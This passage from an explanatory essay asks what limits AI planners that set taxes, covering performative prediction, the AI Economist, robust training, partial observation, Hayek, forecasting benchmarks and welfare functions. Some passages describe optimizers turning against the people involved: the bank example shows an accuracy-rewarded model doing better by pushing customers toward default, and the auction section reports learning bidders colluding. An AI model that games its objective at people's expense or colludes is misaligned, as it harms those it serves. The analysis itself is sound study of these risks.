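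The rate is now 20%, so the council measures 0.4/1.2, or 0.33, and the formula gives a best rate of 75%. At 75% the town raises 0.328, about 15% less than the 0.385 it could have raised at 58%. The council correctly measured how residents respond at a rate of 20%, but they respond differently at 75%.

If the council measures again at the new rate each year and applies the formula again, it gets:

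| Year | Tax rate | Revenue | Elasticity measured | Rate for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.192 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.328 | 0.86 | 54% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.382 | 0.70 | 59% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.385 | 0.74 | 57% |

Each year the rate is on the other side of the best rate, 57.7%, and about a quarter as far from it as the year before, so it soon settles there. At that point the formula returns the rate the town already has.

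### Predictions that change what they predict

The town's loop is an example of a more general problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes the customer more likely to default.

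Organizations usually deal with this by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues describe a repeated process in which an organization uses a model, people respond, and the organization fits the next model to the resulting data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that result from its use gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest possible error after people respond to it.

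Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people's responses aren't too sensitive to changes in the model. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

The town example shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose the town's income is 1 − t⁸, where t is the tax rate. Residents barely react to rates up to 50% but react sharply to higher ones, and the best rate is 76%. Starting from 20%, the council would first set a rate of almost 100%, and its rate would end up alternating between about 55% and 95%. On average it would collect about a third less than it could. If it moved only halfway towards the rate the formula gives each year, it would go from 20% to 60% to 76% and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a gradual method, which adjusts the model in small steps instead of refitting it completely each time.

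*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that any method that keeps updating will converge to stability if its average regret falls towards zero. Poker programs track the same kind of measure.

But a stable model can be worse than the optimal one. In the town they are the same, because the formula returns the current rate only when revenue is at its peak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where they differ, which can be restated as a bank with two equal groups of customers. If the bank's forecasts had no influence, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. But a forecast above 50% raises a group's actual default rate, and a forecast below 50% lowers it, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

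For the riskier group, a forecast of 70% leads to 74% defaulting. The bank retrains and forecasts 74%, and with further retraining the forecast settles at 75%, which matches the default rate. The bank's average squared error is then 0.188. It could reduce this to 0.183 by forecasting 83%. That forecast would be too high, but it would push the default rate up to 77%, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. An organization that rewards a system only for accuracy may therefore reward it for making people's lives more predictable, even when this harms them.

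Perdomo and colleagues assume only that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data, so they don't need to know why people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, gives this as the main difference from methods that model people's goals. The theory therefore applies widely, but its assumption can fail for taxes, which often have thresholds where a small change in the law can lead people to reorganize a business.

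The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response. The gold-bar trick breaks this assumption, because the same payroll tax raises less money after advisers discover it. The town would then be searching for a best rate that keeps changing.

### When measuring takes years

The town found its best rate because residents adjusted fully within a year. If each round instead took ten years, because people need time to change jobs, the town would spend a decade at 75%. It would lose about as much revenue as it collects in a year and a half at the best rate. The errors in later rounds would lose much less.

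Measuring early can be worse than waiting. In the Danish estimates, the early response was only about 40% of the long-run one. If the council always measures that early, its rate settles at 75% instead of 58%, and each new measurement appears to confirm that rate. The council then permanently collects 14% less than it could.

The council also needs tax changes to measure anything, because it can't learn about other rates while everybody pays 75%. Changing taxes more often wouldn't solve the problem, because people would still be adjusting to the last change, as in the LLM Economist.

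When measurements are slow or expensive, smaller first steps make sense. If the town had raised its tax from 20% to 30%, the elasticity would have risen from 0.33 to 0.46. A straight line through those two points gives a best rate of 56%, which raises 0.384, almost the maximum. A trial at 30% would have done less harm than ten years at 75%. This works because the town's elasticity rises smoothly. In the town with income 1 − t⁸, a trial at 30% would have revealed almost nothing about the best rate.

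### Does learning together solve the problem?

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues make the bold claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". They reason that the workers and the planner adapt to each other during training. When the planner tries a new tax schedule, the workers learn new strategies for it, so the planner never relies on an elasticity measured under an old tax.

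The AI Economist answers part of Lucas's argument, because its workers changed their behaviour when taxes changed. They even learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. The critique still applies to an agent-based model in which households always spend 94% of their income, because a tax could change that share. It also applies to the type of design Rawat describes, in which one planner learns while the rest of the economy stays a fixed environment.

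But the method still requires workers' preferences and possible actions to stay constant. Each worker has the same fixed taste for money and dislike of effort, and can take only the actions in the program. Workers can't hide income, emigrate or vote.

Economists accepted a similar trade-off after Lucas's critique. They built models that derive behaviour from people's preferences and firms' goals. As arpitrage and Imas note, the predictions are only as good as the model. The AI Economist can handle richer behaviour than most such models, but the tastes and possible actions of its simulated people are still assumptions.

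They also assume that workers are rational, arguing that taxes involve high stakes and that people face them repeatedly. The assumption is reasonable for a company with a tax department but much less so for someone filling in a form once a year.

### Testing the planner on unfamiliar workers

Some of the same researchers later tested what happens when the assumptions about workers' tastes are slightly wrong, in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023). They trained the AI Economist's planner with workers whose risk aversion, the η in their utility formula, was 0.23. They then had the planner tax workers who had learned with other values of η.

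For a worker with 100 coins, going from 0.23 to 0.27 makes one more coin worth 17% less compared with effort, so people work less. The table shows the planner's score, equality times productivity, for different tax schedules. The schedule in the last row was trained with a different method from the other learned schedules.

| Tax schedule | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
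| No tax | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 |
| US federal rates | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 |
| Saez formula | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 |
| Learned at η = 0.23 | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 |
| Learned at η = 0.11 | 683 | 506 | 253 | 140 |
| Learned at η = 0.27 | 603 | 477 | 339 | 137 |
| Worst-case training at η = 0.23 | 646 | 514 | 375 | 164 |

With the workers it trained with, the learned tax scored 386, slightly above the Saez formula's 381. With workers at 0.27, it scored 123, compared with 189 for the Saez formula and 162 for no tax. A government that tested the schedule only on the original workers would not have seen that it could do worse than no tax.

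Unfamiliar workers don't fully explain that failure. A planner trained with workers at 0.27 still scored only 137 with them, well below the Saez formula. The learning method seems to have trouble with these workers even when the planner has trained with them.

The planner trained at 0.11 is a clearer sign that planners depend on the workers they train with. It was the best of all at 0.11, but with workers at 0.23 it scored 253, far below the 326 of an economy without taxes. The damage also depends on whether the training value is too low or too high. The planner trained at 0.23 still beat Saez at 0.11 and 0.19.

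### Training against the worst plausible response

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train the planner with workers who partly try to make it fail. The reasoning is easiest to see in a small example from their paper, retold here as a choice between two taxes:

| | Residents choose their best response | Residents choose a slightly worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Tax A | Planner 100, residents 100 | Planner 50, residents 99 |
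| Tax B | Planner 99, residents 100 | Planner 99, residents 99 |

A planner that trains only with perfect optimizers will choose Tax A, because it scores 100 instead of 99. But under Tax A, residents lose only one point by choosing the other response, and the planner then loses half its score. Residents might do this by mistake, out of habit, or because their tastes differ slightly from what the planner assumed. Tax B is safer and scores only one point less.

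Worst-case training looks for such risks automatically. For each policy, it searches for the response that hurts the planner most, among responses that cost the workers no more than a set allowance. The planner then chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

maximize over policies (minimum over plausible responses of the planner's score)

In practice, each simulated worker trains on a mixture of two goals, raising its own utility and lowering the planner's score. The method estimates how much utility the worker loses compared with its best alternative, and adjusts the mixture to keep that loss near the allowance. If the allowance is too small, the method reduces to ordinary training. A very large one would make the planner prepare for workers who ruin themselves just to lower its score.

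Zhao and colleagues prove that a single allowance for error covers workers whose goals differ slightly from the planner's estimate, workers who don't quite optimize, and workers who think further ahead. The exact worst case is too hard to compute in general, so they approximate it.

At η = 0.27, this training raised the planner's score from 123 to 164, closing about 60% of the gap with the Saez formula. It lowered the planner's score with the original workers by 11 points. Zhao and colleagues say their method is within the margin of error of the best result for every type of worker, but the figures don't support this at η = 0.27, where the Saez formula leads by 25 points and the margins of error are 9 points and 1 point. Their headline gain of 15% was measured against no tax, with the original workers.

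The workers in these tests had different tastes but chose from the same set of actions. Worst-case training can prepare a planner for people who use those actions in unexpected ways, but not for a tax dodge missing from the simulator.

### Newer simulators that adapt

More recent studies extend both ideas by letting simulated people adapt and by training planners for difficult conditions. *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a macroeconomic agent-based model with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Policies learned through ordinary reinforcement learning became noticeably less effective when the model changed slightly. Adversarial training, in which the planner practises against deliberately difficult changes, made the policies hold up better, even under kinds of change not included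 in training. This is stronger evidence than a test on familiar changes alone, though the researchers still made all the changes inside a simulator.

In *ADAGE*, Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) aim to build adaptation into agent-based models in general. Most learning agents in such models have to train again whenever a tax changes. Each household in ADAGE observes the tax rates, so one strategy covers many possible taxes. An outer agent, playing the government, adjusts the taxes while the households learn.

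In the tax experiment, households chose how much to work and save, and the government set the level and progressivity of taxes on income and wealth. With the learned taxes, social welfare rose well above its level without taxes. Households worked less, earned higher wages and saved less, and wealth became more equal. However, Evans and colleagues compared the learned taxes only with no taxes, which is an easier test than comparing them with the Saez formula. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a useful tax in its simulator, but not whether that tax is better than the ones economists already have.

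Another experiment in the conference version of *ADAGE* used data from real people. In laboratory markets, prices fluctuate more than they would if everyone were perfectly rational. The outer agent adjusted how rational the simulated traders were until their prices resembled those from the laboratory, and the result fitted better than a model of rational traders did. Using human data to set how rational agents are is better than assuming it, but a fit to one market doesn't show that the same people would be equally rational about a tax.

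Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, tested how far learning households adapt to a change in monetary policy. The households lived for about 27 simulated years with a constant money supply. Without warning, the money supply then began to grow by 1% a day, or almost 38-fold in a year. Money loses value so quickly under this policy that a household with *rational expectations*, one that fully understands the new economy, cuts its money holdings by about 90%. After around 60 years under the policy, the learning households had cut theirs by only 22–25%.

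Shi sees the learning household as a middle ground between people who understand everything and people who merely repeat the past. Real people may well be somewhere in between, but Shi did not compare the household with data from real high inflations. The result also depends on the design of the learner. Inflation settled at about 1% a day when the household experimented more, and 1.5% when it experimented less.

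Shi chose such an extreme policy because the learning household struggles to notice a change that makes little difference to its score. Even hyperinflation reduces consumption by only about 0.3% in the fully rational version of this model. A simulated household might therefore barely react to an ordinary policy change, and a planner could wrongly conclude that people don't mind it.

Another approach is to test whether a model can learn from data alone how an economy will respond. Arpitrage and Imas trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on data from a standard simulated economy, then tested it on policy settings that weren't in the training data. It usually got the direction of the immediate effect and the rough size of the later effect right, but its forecasts fluctuated too much in between. Its errors were about a tenth as large as those of the simple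 regressions Lucas criticized, although the comparison favoured the transformer because it also received the settings of the economy. In a fairer follow-up, it received only the economic data and still beat a standard statistical method. The bloggers conclude that AI makes Lucas's critique less of a practical problem for policies close to familiar ones, but doesn't eliminate the problem.

Only one of these simulators has citizens who can replace the people in charge. Karten and colleagues argue that the elections in their LLM Economist reduce the problem Lucas identified, because the rules can evolve with the economy. But the workers could only choose who set the tax rates. They could not vote for a different kind of tax, and no court could strike down a tax.

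## Observable states: what a planner can know about a society

The AI Economist's planner had exact, immediate data on every worker's coins, materials and income. A finance ministry receives tax returns months after people earn the money, and the returns omit some income. Incomplete data doesn't by itself rule out an AI planner, since poker programs and DeepNash beat strong players with much of the state hidden. An agent's success depends on how much information it has about the things it can't observe.

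### Partial observation

A problem is *partially observable* when the agent receives an observation, o, instead of the state, s. The mathematical version adds two things to the Markov decision process: a set of possible observations, and a function O(o | s) that gives the probability of observing o when the state is s. The agent keeps a *belief*, b(s), which is a probability for each possible state. After each observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

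new b(s) = O(o | s) × b(s) / Σ O(o | s′) × b(s′)

The sum runs over all the possible states s′. If the state also changes between observations, the agent first adjusts its belief for that.

In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king with equal probability. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, a bet raises the probability of a king from 50% to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. In Texas hold'em, the same calculation covers the 1,225 hands an opponent might hold at the start.

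The calculation needs a complete list of possible states, their starting odds, and the function O. In poker, the list and the odds come from the deck. O depends on the opponent's habits. In two-player games, a program that doesn't know those habits can protect itself by playing an equilibrium strategy.

A government may lack all three, and an incomplete list does the most damage. Suppose reported income in the town falls by 10% just after a tax rise. The council can think of two explanations, a recession and shorter working hours, which it considered equally likely before the fall. A fall this sudden would be rare under either one, with a probability of 4% in a recession and 1% if residents were cutting their hours. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a recession is then 80%.

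In fact, local tradespeople have started taking cash and not reporting it, which would make a 10% fall quite likely. That explanation isn't on the council's list, so its probability is zero and stays zero whatever the council observes next. The council could add "something else" to the list, but it would then have to say how likely a 10% fall would be if "something else" were the cause.

### What governments measure late, badly or not at all

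Statisticians can take years to settle on even the size of an economy. In September 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics revised its estimate of output at the end of 2021 from 1.2% below the pre-pandemic level to 0.6% above it.

Undeclared income is harder to measure. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers report separately, and about 55% of the income that nobody else reports. The agency bases these estimates on audits and adds an allowance for income that the auditors missed.

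Governments have no record of people's skills. The planner in The AI Economist had none either, but the simulation defined skill as a single number between 10 and 30, and no such scale exists for a real labour market.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that better statistics would never give a planner what it needs. He was responding to Oskar Lange, who had defended a form of socialism with a central planning board. Hayek began by conceding that if one mind had all the information about resources, techniques and people's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Computers are now very good at such problems.

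But this information is scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and no one has all of it. Much of it is also local and soon out of date. Hayek's examples include an idle machine, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a ship about to sail half empty.

Statistics can't convey this knowledge, because they add together things that differ in location and quality. A national total for coal doesn't show whether half of it is at the wrong port. Some of the knowledge is also unspoken, since people constantly rely on habits and rules they could not explain.

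Hayek concludes that the people on the spot should make the decisions. They know little about the rest of the economy, but they can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Its users then economize or switch to substitutes, which raises the prices of the substitutes, and almost none of these people need to know that the mine closed.

This argument is strong against a board that decides who gets the tin, but weaker against a planner that only sets taxes, because a tax leaves people free to decide how to work and what to buy. The planner mainly needs to know how total income responds to the tax, and statistics can provide that total. But the total may hide important effects on particular groups. In the AI Economist's simulation, the tax on one rich builder lowered the income of the gatherers who sold to that builder, and an elasticity estimated from total income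 did not capture this loss.

### Can AI collect the scattered knowledge?

Hayek assumed that knowledge is hard to move. In a 2025 talk, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson said that a key principle for designing organizations is to put knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions with the people who have the knowledge, but an organization could also move the knowledge to the decision-makers. For example, taxi drivers once had to learn a city's streets, but a navigation app now stores that knowledge and can use it to direct thousands of cars at once.

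Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop this into a theory of how AI shifts power towards the centre. As Goldfarb summarizes their argument in a comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, AI lets headquarters acquire unspoken local knowledge and process enough information to coordinate many local branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that early evidence largely fits. They also discuss conditions that still favour local decisions, and warn that economic centralization can lead to political centralization.

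Hayek's examples of knowledge that central planners lack now look weaker. Sensors and shared databases can show headquarters which machines are idle and which ships have space. AI can also read the messages and reports that a statistician would once have had to reduce to a number.

However, some knowledge exists only when people choose and trade. A family may not know how much a bigger flat is worth to them until they have to give something up for it. A company that predicts what customers will pay usually learns from purchases, and a planner that replaced the market would have no new purchases to learn from. Hayek also pointed out that local knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates. A shop manager who expects headquarters to take over ordering has little reason to keep learning what the neighbourhood likes.

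*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) turns the last point into a mathematical model. In the model, people's efforts to learn about their own situations also add a little to what the whole community knows. When an AI system gives them good personal advice, they make less effort and so contribute less to the community's knowledge. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

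AI therefore weakens Hayek's argument most for physical facts that leave digital records, and much less for people's preferences and the effort they are willing to make, which are the facts a tax planner needs.

### Getting people to reveal what they know

A planner can also try to get people to reveal private information. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead to a good outcome even when people have private information and interests of their own. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review AI researchers' work on the subject, using the auction as their first example.

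Suppose the town has one market stall to rent out. It is worth 100 to a baker, 80 to a florist and 50 to a bookseller, but the council doesn't know these numbers. If the council rents the stall at a fixed price to whoever claims to value it most, everyone will exaggerate. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, everyone will bid less than the stall is worth to them. For example, a baker who expects the florist to bid 80 will offer 81.

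In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows how much the baker gains from three possible bids:

| Baker's bid | Highest rival bid is 80 | Highest rival bid is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Loses the auction, gains 0 | Loses the auction, gains 0 |
| 100 (the truth) | Wins, pays 80, gains 20 | Loses the auction, gains 0 |
| 130 | Wins, pays 80, gains 20 | Wins, pays 120, loses 20 |

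The baker's bid affects whether the baker wins, but not the price. Bidding 100 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. If all three bidders reason this way, the council learns all three values, rents the stall to the baker and collects 80.

The method has a problem when both sides of a trade have private information. Suppose a resident is selling a bicycle that is worth 60 to her and 100 to a buyer. To make both honest, the council could charge the buyer the value the seller states and pay the seller the value the buyer states, so that neither can improve their own price by lying. The buyer then pays 60, the seller receives 100, and the council has to cover the difference of 40. Tacchetti and colleagues note that such markets can't in general combine efficient trade, honest bids, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

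Designing an auction that sells several items at once is also difficult. Economists worked out more than 40 years ago how to raise the most revenue from one item, but they have only partly solved the case of two items and two bidders. A neural network called RegretNet finds the same optimal designs where economists know them, and raises more revenue than earlier designs in some cases where they don't.

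Bidders may also cooperate against the seller. If the florist agrees to stay away, the baker pays 50 for the stall instead of 80, and can return the favour next year. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulation in which learning programs that bid against each other repeatedly colluded more often when winners paid their own bids than in second-price auctions. In laboratory second-price auctions, many people also depart from the auction's logic by bidding more than the item is worth to them.

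An income tax faces the same problem as the auction. If the council taxed people according to how skilled they said they were, everyone would claim to have no skills. Suppose one resident can earn 100 and another only 40, and the skilled resident dislikes the extra effort of earning 100 as much as losing 15. If the council taxes an income of 100 at 70 and an income of 40 at nothing, the skilled resident will earn 40 and keep all of it. The council can tax the income of 100 at no more than 45, which leaves the skilled resident 55, or 40 after subtracting 15 for the effort. To find this limit, the council has to know how much the resident dislikes the effort, which is also private.

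### Predicting individual lives

Governments also try to predict what will happen to particular people, for example when they decide which children need protection. The largest test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict them for the rest.

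The organizers scored each entry with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. Across 160 teams, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average.

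A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus a measure from age nine that was related to the outcome. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice by using the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*). Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure typically predicted only slightly better than a simple one.

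### Missing data or chance

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error in predicting life outcomes into two parts. *Irreducible error* comes from differences in outcome among people whose records are identical. *Learning error* comes from misestimating the average outcome for those people.

Suppose four children have identical records and later get average grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean of these grades is 3, and a model predicts 2.5 for each child. The grades' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, which is the irreducible error. The squared distance between 2.5 and 3 is 0.25, which is the learning error. The two add up to 0.75, the model's average squared error.

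Surveying more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could raise the learning error, because there would be fewer similar families to learn from. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

To find out what the data lacked, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had predicted grades of 3.15 but got 1.75. He attended an online school and worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs. A girl they call Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it didn't reveal that there had been physical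 fights and calls to the police. A better question at age nine could have captured more of Hennessey's situation, but no question asked then could have captured Charles's move to the basement years later.

Irreducible error therefore includes both missing data and chance. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In their competition, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some entries used a survey of about a thousand people, and others used government registers covering about four million. The score, F1, is 1 for a perfect model and combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who have a child.

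| | Survey | Government registers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, which the registers did not record. A model that used only those intentions scored 0.64. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the two columns hard to compare directly, but the survey model also had smaller errors when the researchers tested both models on the same people. Adding more people to the register data barely helped beyond about 100,000. A language model trained on written life histories scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* that this approach improved when the histories included a conventional model's predictions.

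Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest score a model could reach by simulating people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological chance, such as how many months conception takes. Even a model that had learned everything about these people could not reach a perfect score of 1. Biological chance accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of the 0.24 points between the best survey entry and a perfect score. The rest comes from missing data, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance, such as a couple separating, and we can't tell from the competition how much each contributes.

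A planner that sets taxes can often ignore this kind of chance. If each of 10,000 residents independently has a 5% chance of losing their job this year, the planner can't predict who will, but the total will usually be between about 455 and 545. The total is harder to predict when many people's jobs depend on the same event. If 400 of the residents work in one factory, the planner's forecast depends mostly on whether it expects that factory to close.

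### AI forecasters and human experts

AI systems now forecast events about as well as the best people. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

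Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated them. But a comparison with new human forecasts gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a difference far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August, and withdraws an earlier view that they could not compete.

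Market prices are still hard to beat as forecasts. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on events. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they saw, and that none had clearly beaten it. This fits Hayek's argument, since the price already combines what many traders know.

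Most of these questions ask what will happen, but a government choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if it acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

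Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all years are bad for the town, with income falling by 5%, and half are good, with income rising by 5%. The council raises taxes in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones, and the tax has no effect on income. Income then falls by an average of 3% in years with a tax rise and grows by an average of 3% in years without one. These figures are correct, but a council that reads them as the effect of the tax will wrongly conclude that it lowers income growth by six percentage points.

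To answer the causal question, a forecaster has to compare years that were alike in every relevant way except the tax. AI systems can work through far more combinations of circumstances than people can, but only those that someone has thought to include. The answers are also hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened without the tax. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and continue from there many times to measure its effect.

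## Agreed scores: who decides what a society should maximize

Even if a council could predict exactly how every possible tax would affect every resident, it would still have to decide which result was best. AlphaZero's developers did not have to make such a choice, because the rules of chess define what winning is.

Take a town of only two people. Under one tax plan, both end up with 10 coins. Under another, one ends up with 5 coins and the other with 30. Four social welfare functions score the plans like this:

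| Score | Both have 10 | One has 5, the other 30 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 20 | 35 | Unequal |
| Sum of the logarithms of income | 4.61 | 5.01 | Unequal |
| Income of the worst-off person | 10 | 5 | Equal |
| Equality times productivity | 20 | 10 | Equal |

Under total income, a coin counts the same whoever gets it. With logarithms, doubling anyone's income counts the same, so a coin counts for more when it goes to a poorer person. The unequal plan still scores higher, because tripling one income outweighs halving the other. The third score, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's income.

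Equality times productivity, one of the AI Economist's two scores, looks like a compromise. Some algebra shows what it rewards. If N people stand in order from the poorest (i = 1) to the richest (i = N), and C_i is each person's number of coins, the score equals

Σ 2(N − i)/(N − 1) × C_i

With four people, a coin counts 2 for the poorest, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and 0 for the richest. The planner's score doesn't rise when the richest person gets richer, unless some of the money reaches other people. Many voters would object if a politician stated that principle openly, but it is hard to spot in the formula.

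Economists often use a family of scores that makes the judgement explicit:

W = Σ C_i^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)

The number ρ sets how strongly the score penalizes inequality. At 0 the score is total income, at 1 it is the sum of the logarithms of incomes, and at very high values only the worst-off person matters. An extra coin counts 2^ρ times as much for someone with half the income. The two plans tie when ρ is about 1.5, so the choice between them depends on whether an extra coin should count more than about 2.9 times as much for someone with half the income.

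The formula has the same mathematical form as the one for a simulated worker's taste for money. Researchers can try to measure a person's taste from their choices, but they can't determine ρ from choices alone, because ρ specifies how to weigh one person against another.

These scores also count only income. If the person with 30 coins worked six times as long as the person with 5, some residents would think the unequal plan fair. Others would ask whether the person with 5 coins was ill. The choice of score can also change the taxes people face, since the AI Economist's planner learned different taxes for each of its two scores.

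### Why a vote may not settle it

The council could let the residents vote. Suppose there are three plans: a low tax with a poor public school, a medium tax with an average school, and a high tax with an excellent one. Ana wants to pay as little as possible. Ben prefers the medium plan and would rather pay more than see the school decline. Chloe has children and wants the excellent school most. If she can't have it, she prefers the low tax, which would let her afford a private school.

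| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Low | Medium | High |
| Ben | Medium | High | Low |
| Chloe | High | Low | Medium |

Ana and Chloe prefer low to medium, so low beats medium by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer medium to high, and Ben and Chloe prefer high to low, so each plan loses to another. If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the tax.

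The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no cleverer way of combining rankings fully solves this problem. His theorem covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. It asks for four things:

- The rule gives a consistent group ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
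- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Each condition sounds modest, but no rule meets all four.

Majority voting between pairs of plans fails the first condition. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, avoids cycles but fails the third condition. Suppose three residents rank the plans low, medium, high, and two rank them medium, high, low. Medium wins with 7 points, against 6 for low and 2 for high. If the council drops the high plan, which nobody ranked first, low beats medium by three votes to two.

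People may also misreport their rankings to get a better result. Tacchetti and colleagues note that a voting system based on rankings can prevent this only by accepting other defects, such as a dictator, a restricted set of options, or cycles.

Each way round the theorem gives up one of its assumptions. One way relies on people's preferences following a simple pattern, in which the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose five residents with such preferences favour flat tax rates of 20%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%. Then 35% beats every lower rate with the votes of the three residents who want at least 35%, and every higher rate with the votes of the three who want at most 35%. Chloe breaks this pattern because she likes the middle plan least. Tax schedules with seven separate rates don't lie along a line, and usually some other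 schedule would beat any given one in a vote.

Another way is to ask people for more than a ranking. Suppose the high plan is worth 10 coins more to Chloe than her worst option, while Ana and Ben each value their best plan at only 3 coins more than their worst. Adding up everyone's values can then break the cycle in favour of the high plan. All the welfare functions in the first table need this kind of information because they compare amounts across people. But Ana now has a reason to claim that the low tax is worth 30 coins to her, and rich residents can honestly name larger sums than poor ones. The council also has to decide how to combine the values, so it still has to choose a score.

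The simplest way is to offer only two options. Majority voting then works well, but somebody has to choose the two.

### What a strong optimizer does to a flawed score

Even when people agree on a goal, someone has to express it as a number that a computer can calculate, and that number usually leaves something out. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

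A small example shows why a better optimizer can make this worse. Suppose a resident who works h hours a week earns h coins, and the effort costs them the equivalent of h²/100 coins. The resident's real gain is the difference, but the council's score counts only income:

| Hours a week | Score (income) | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
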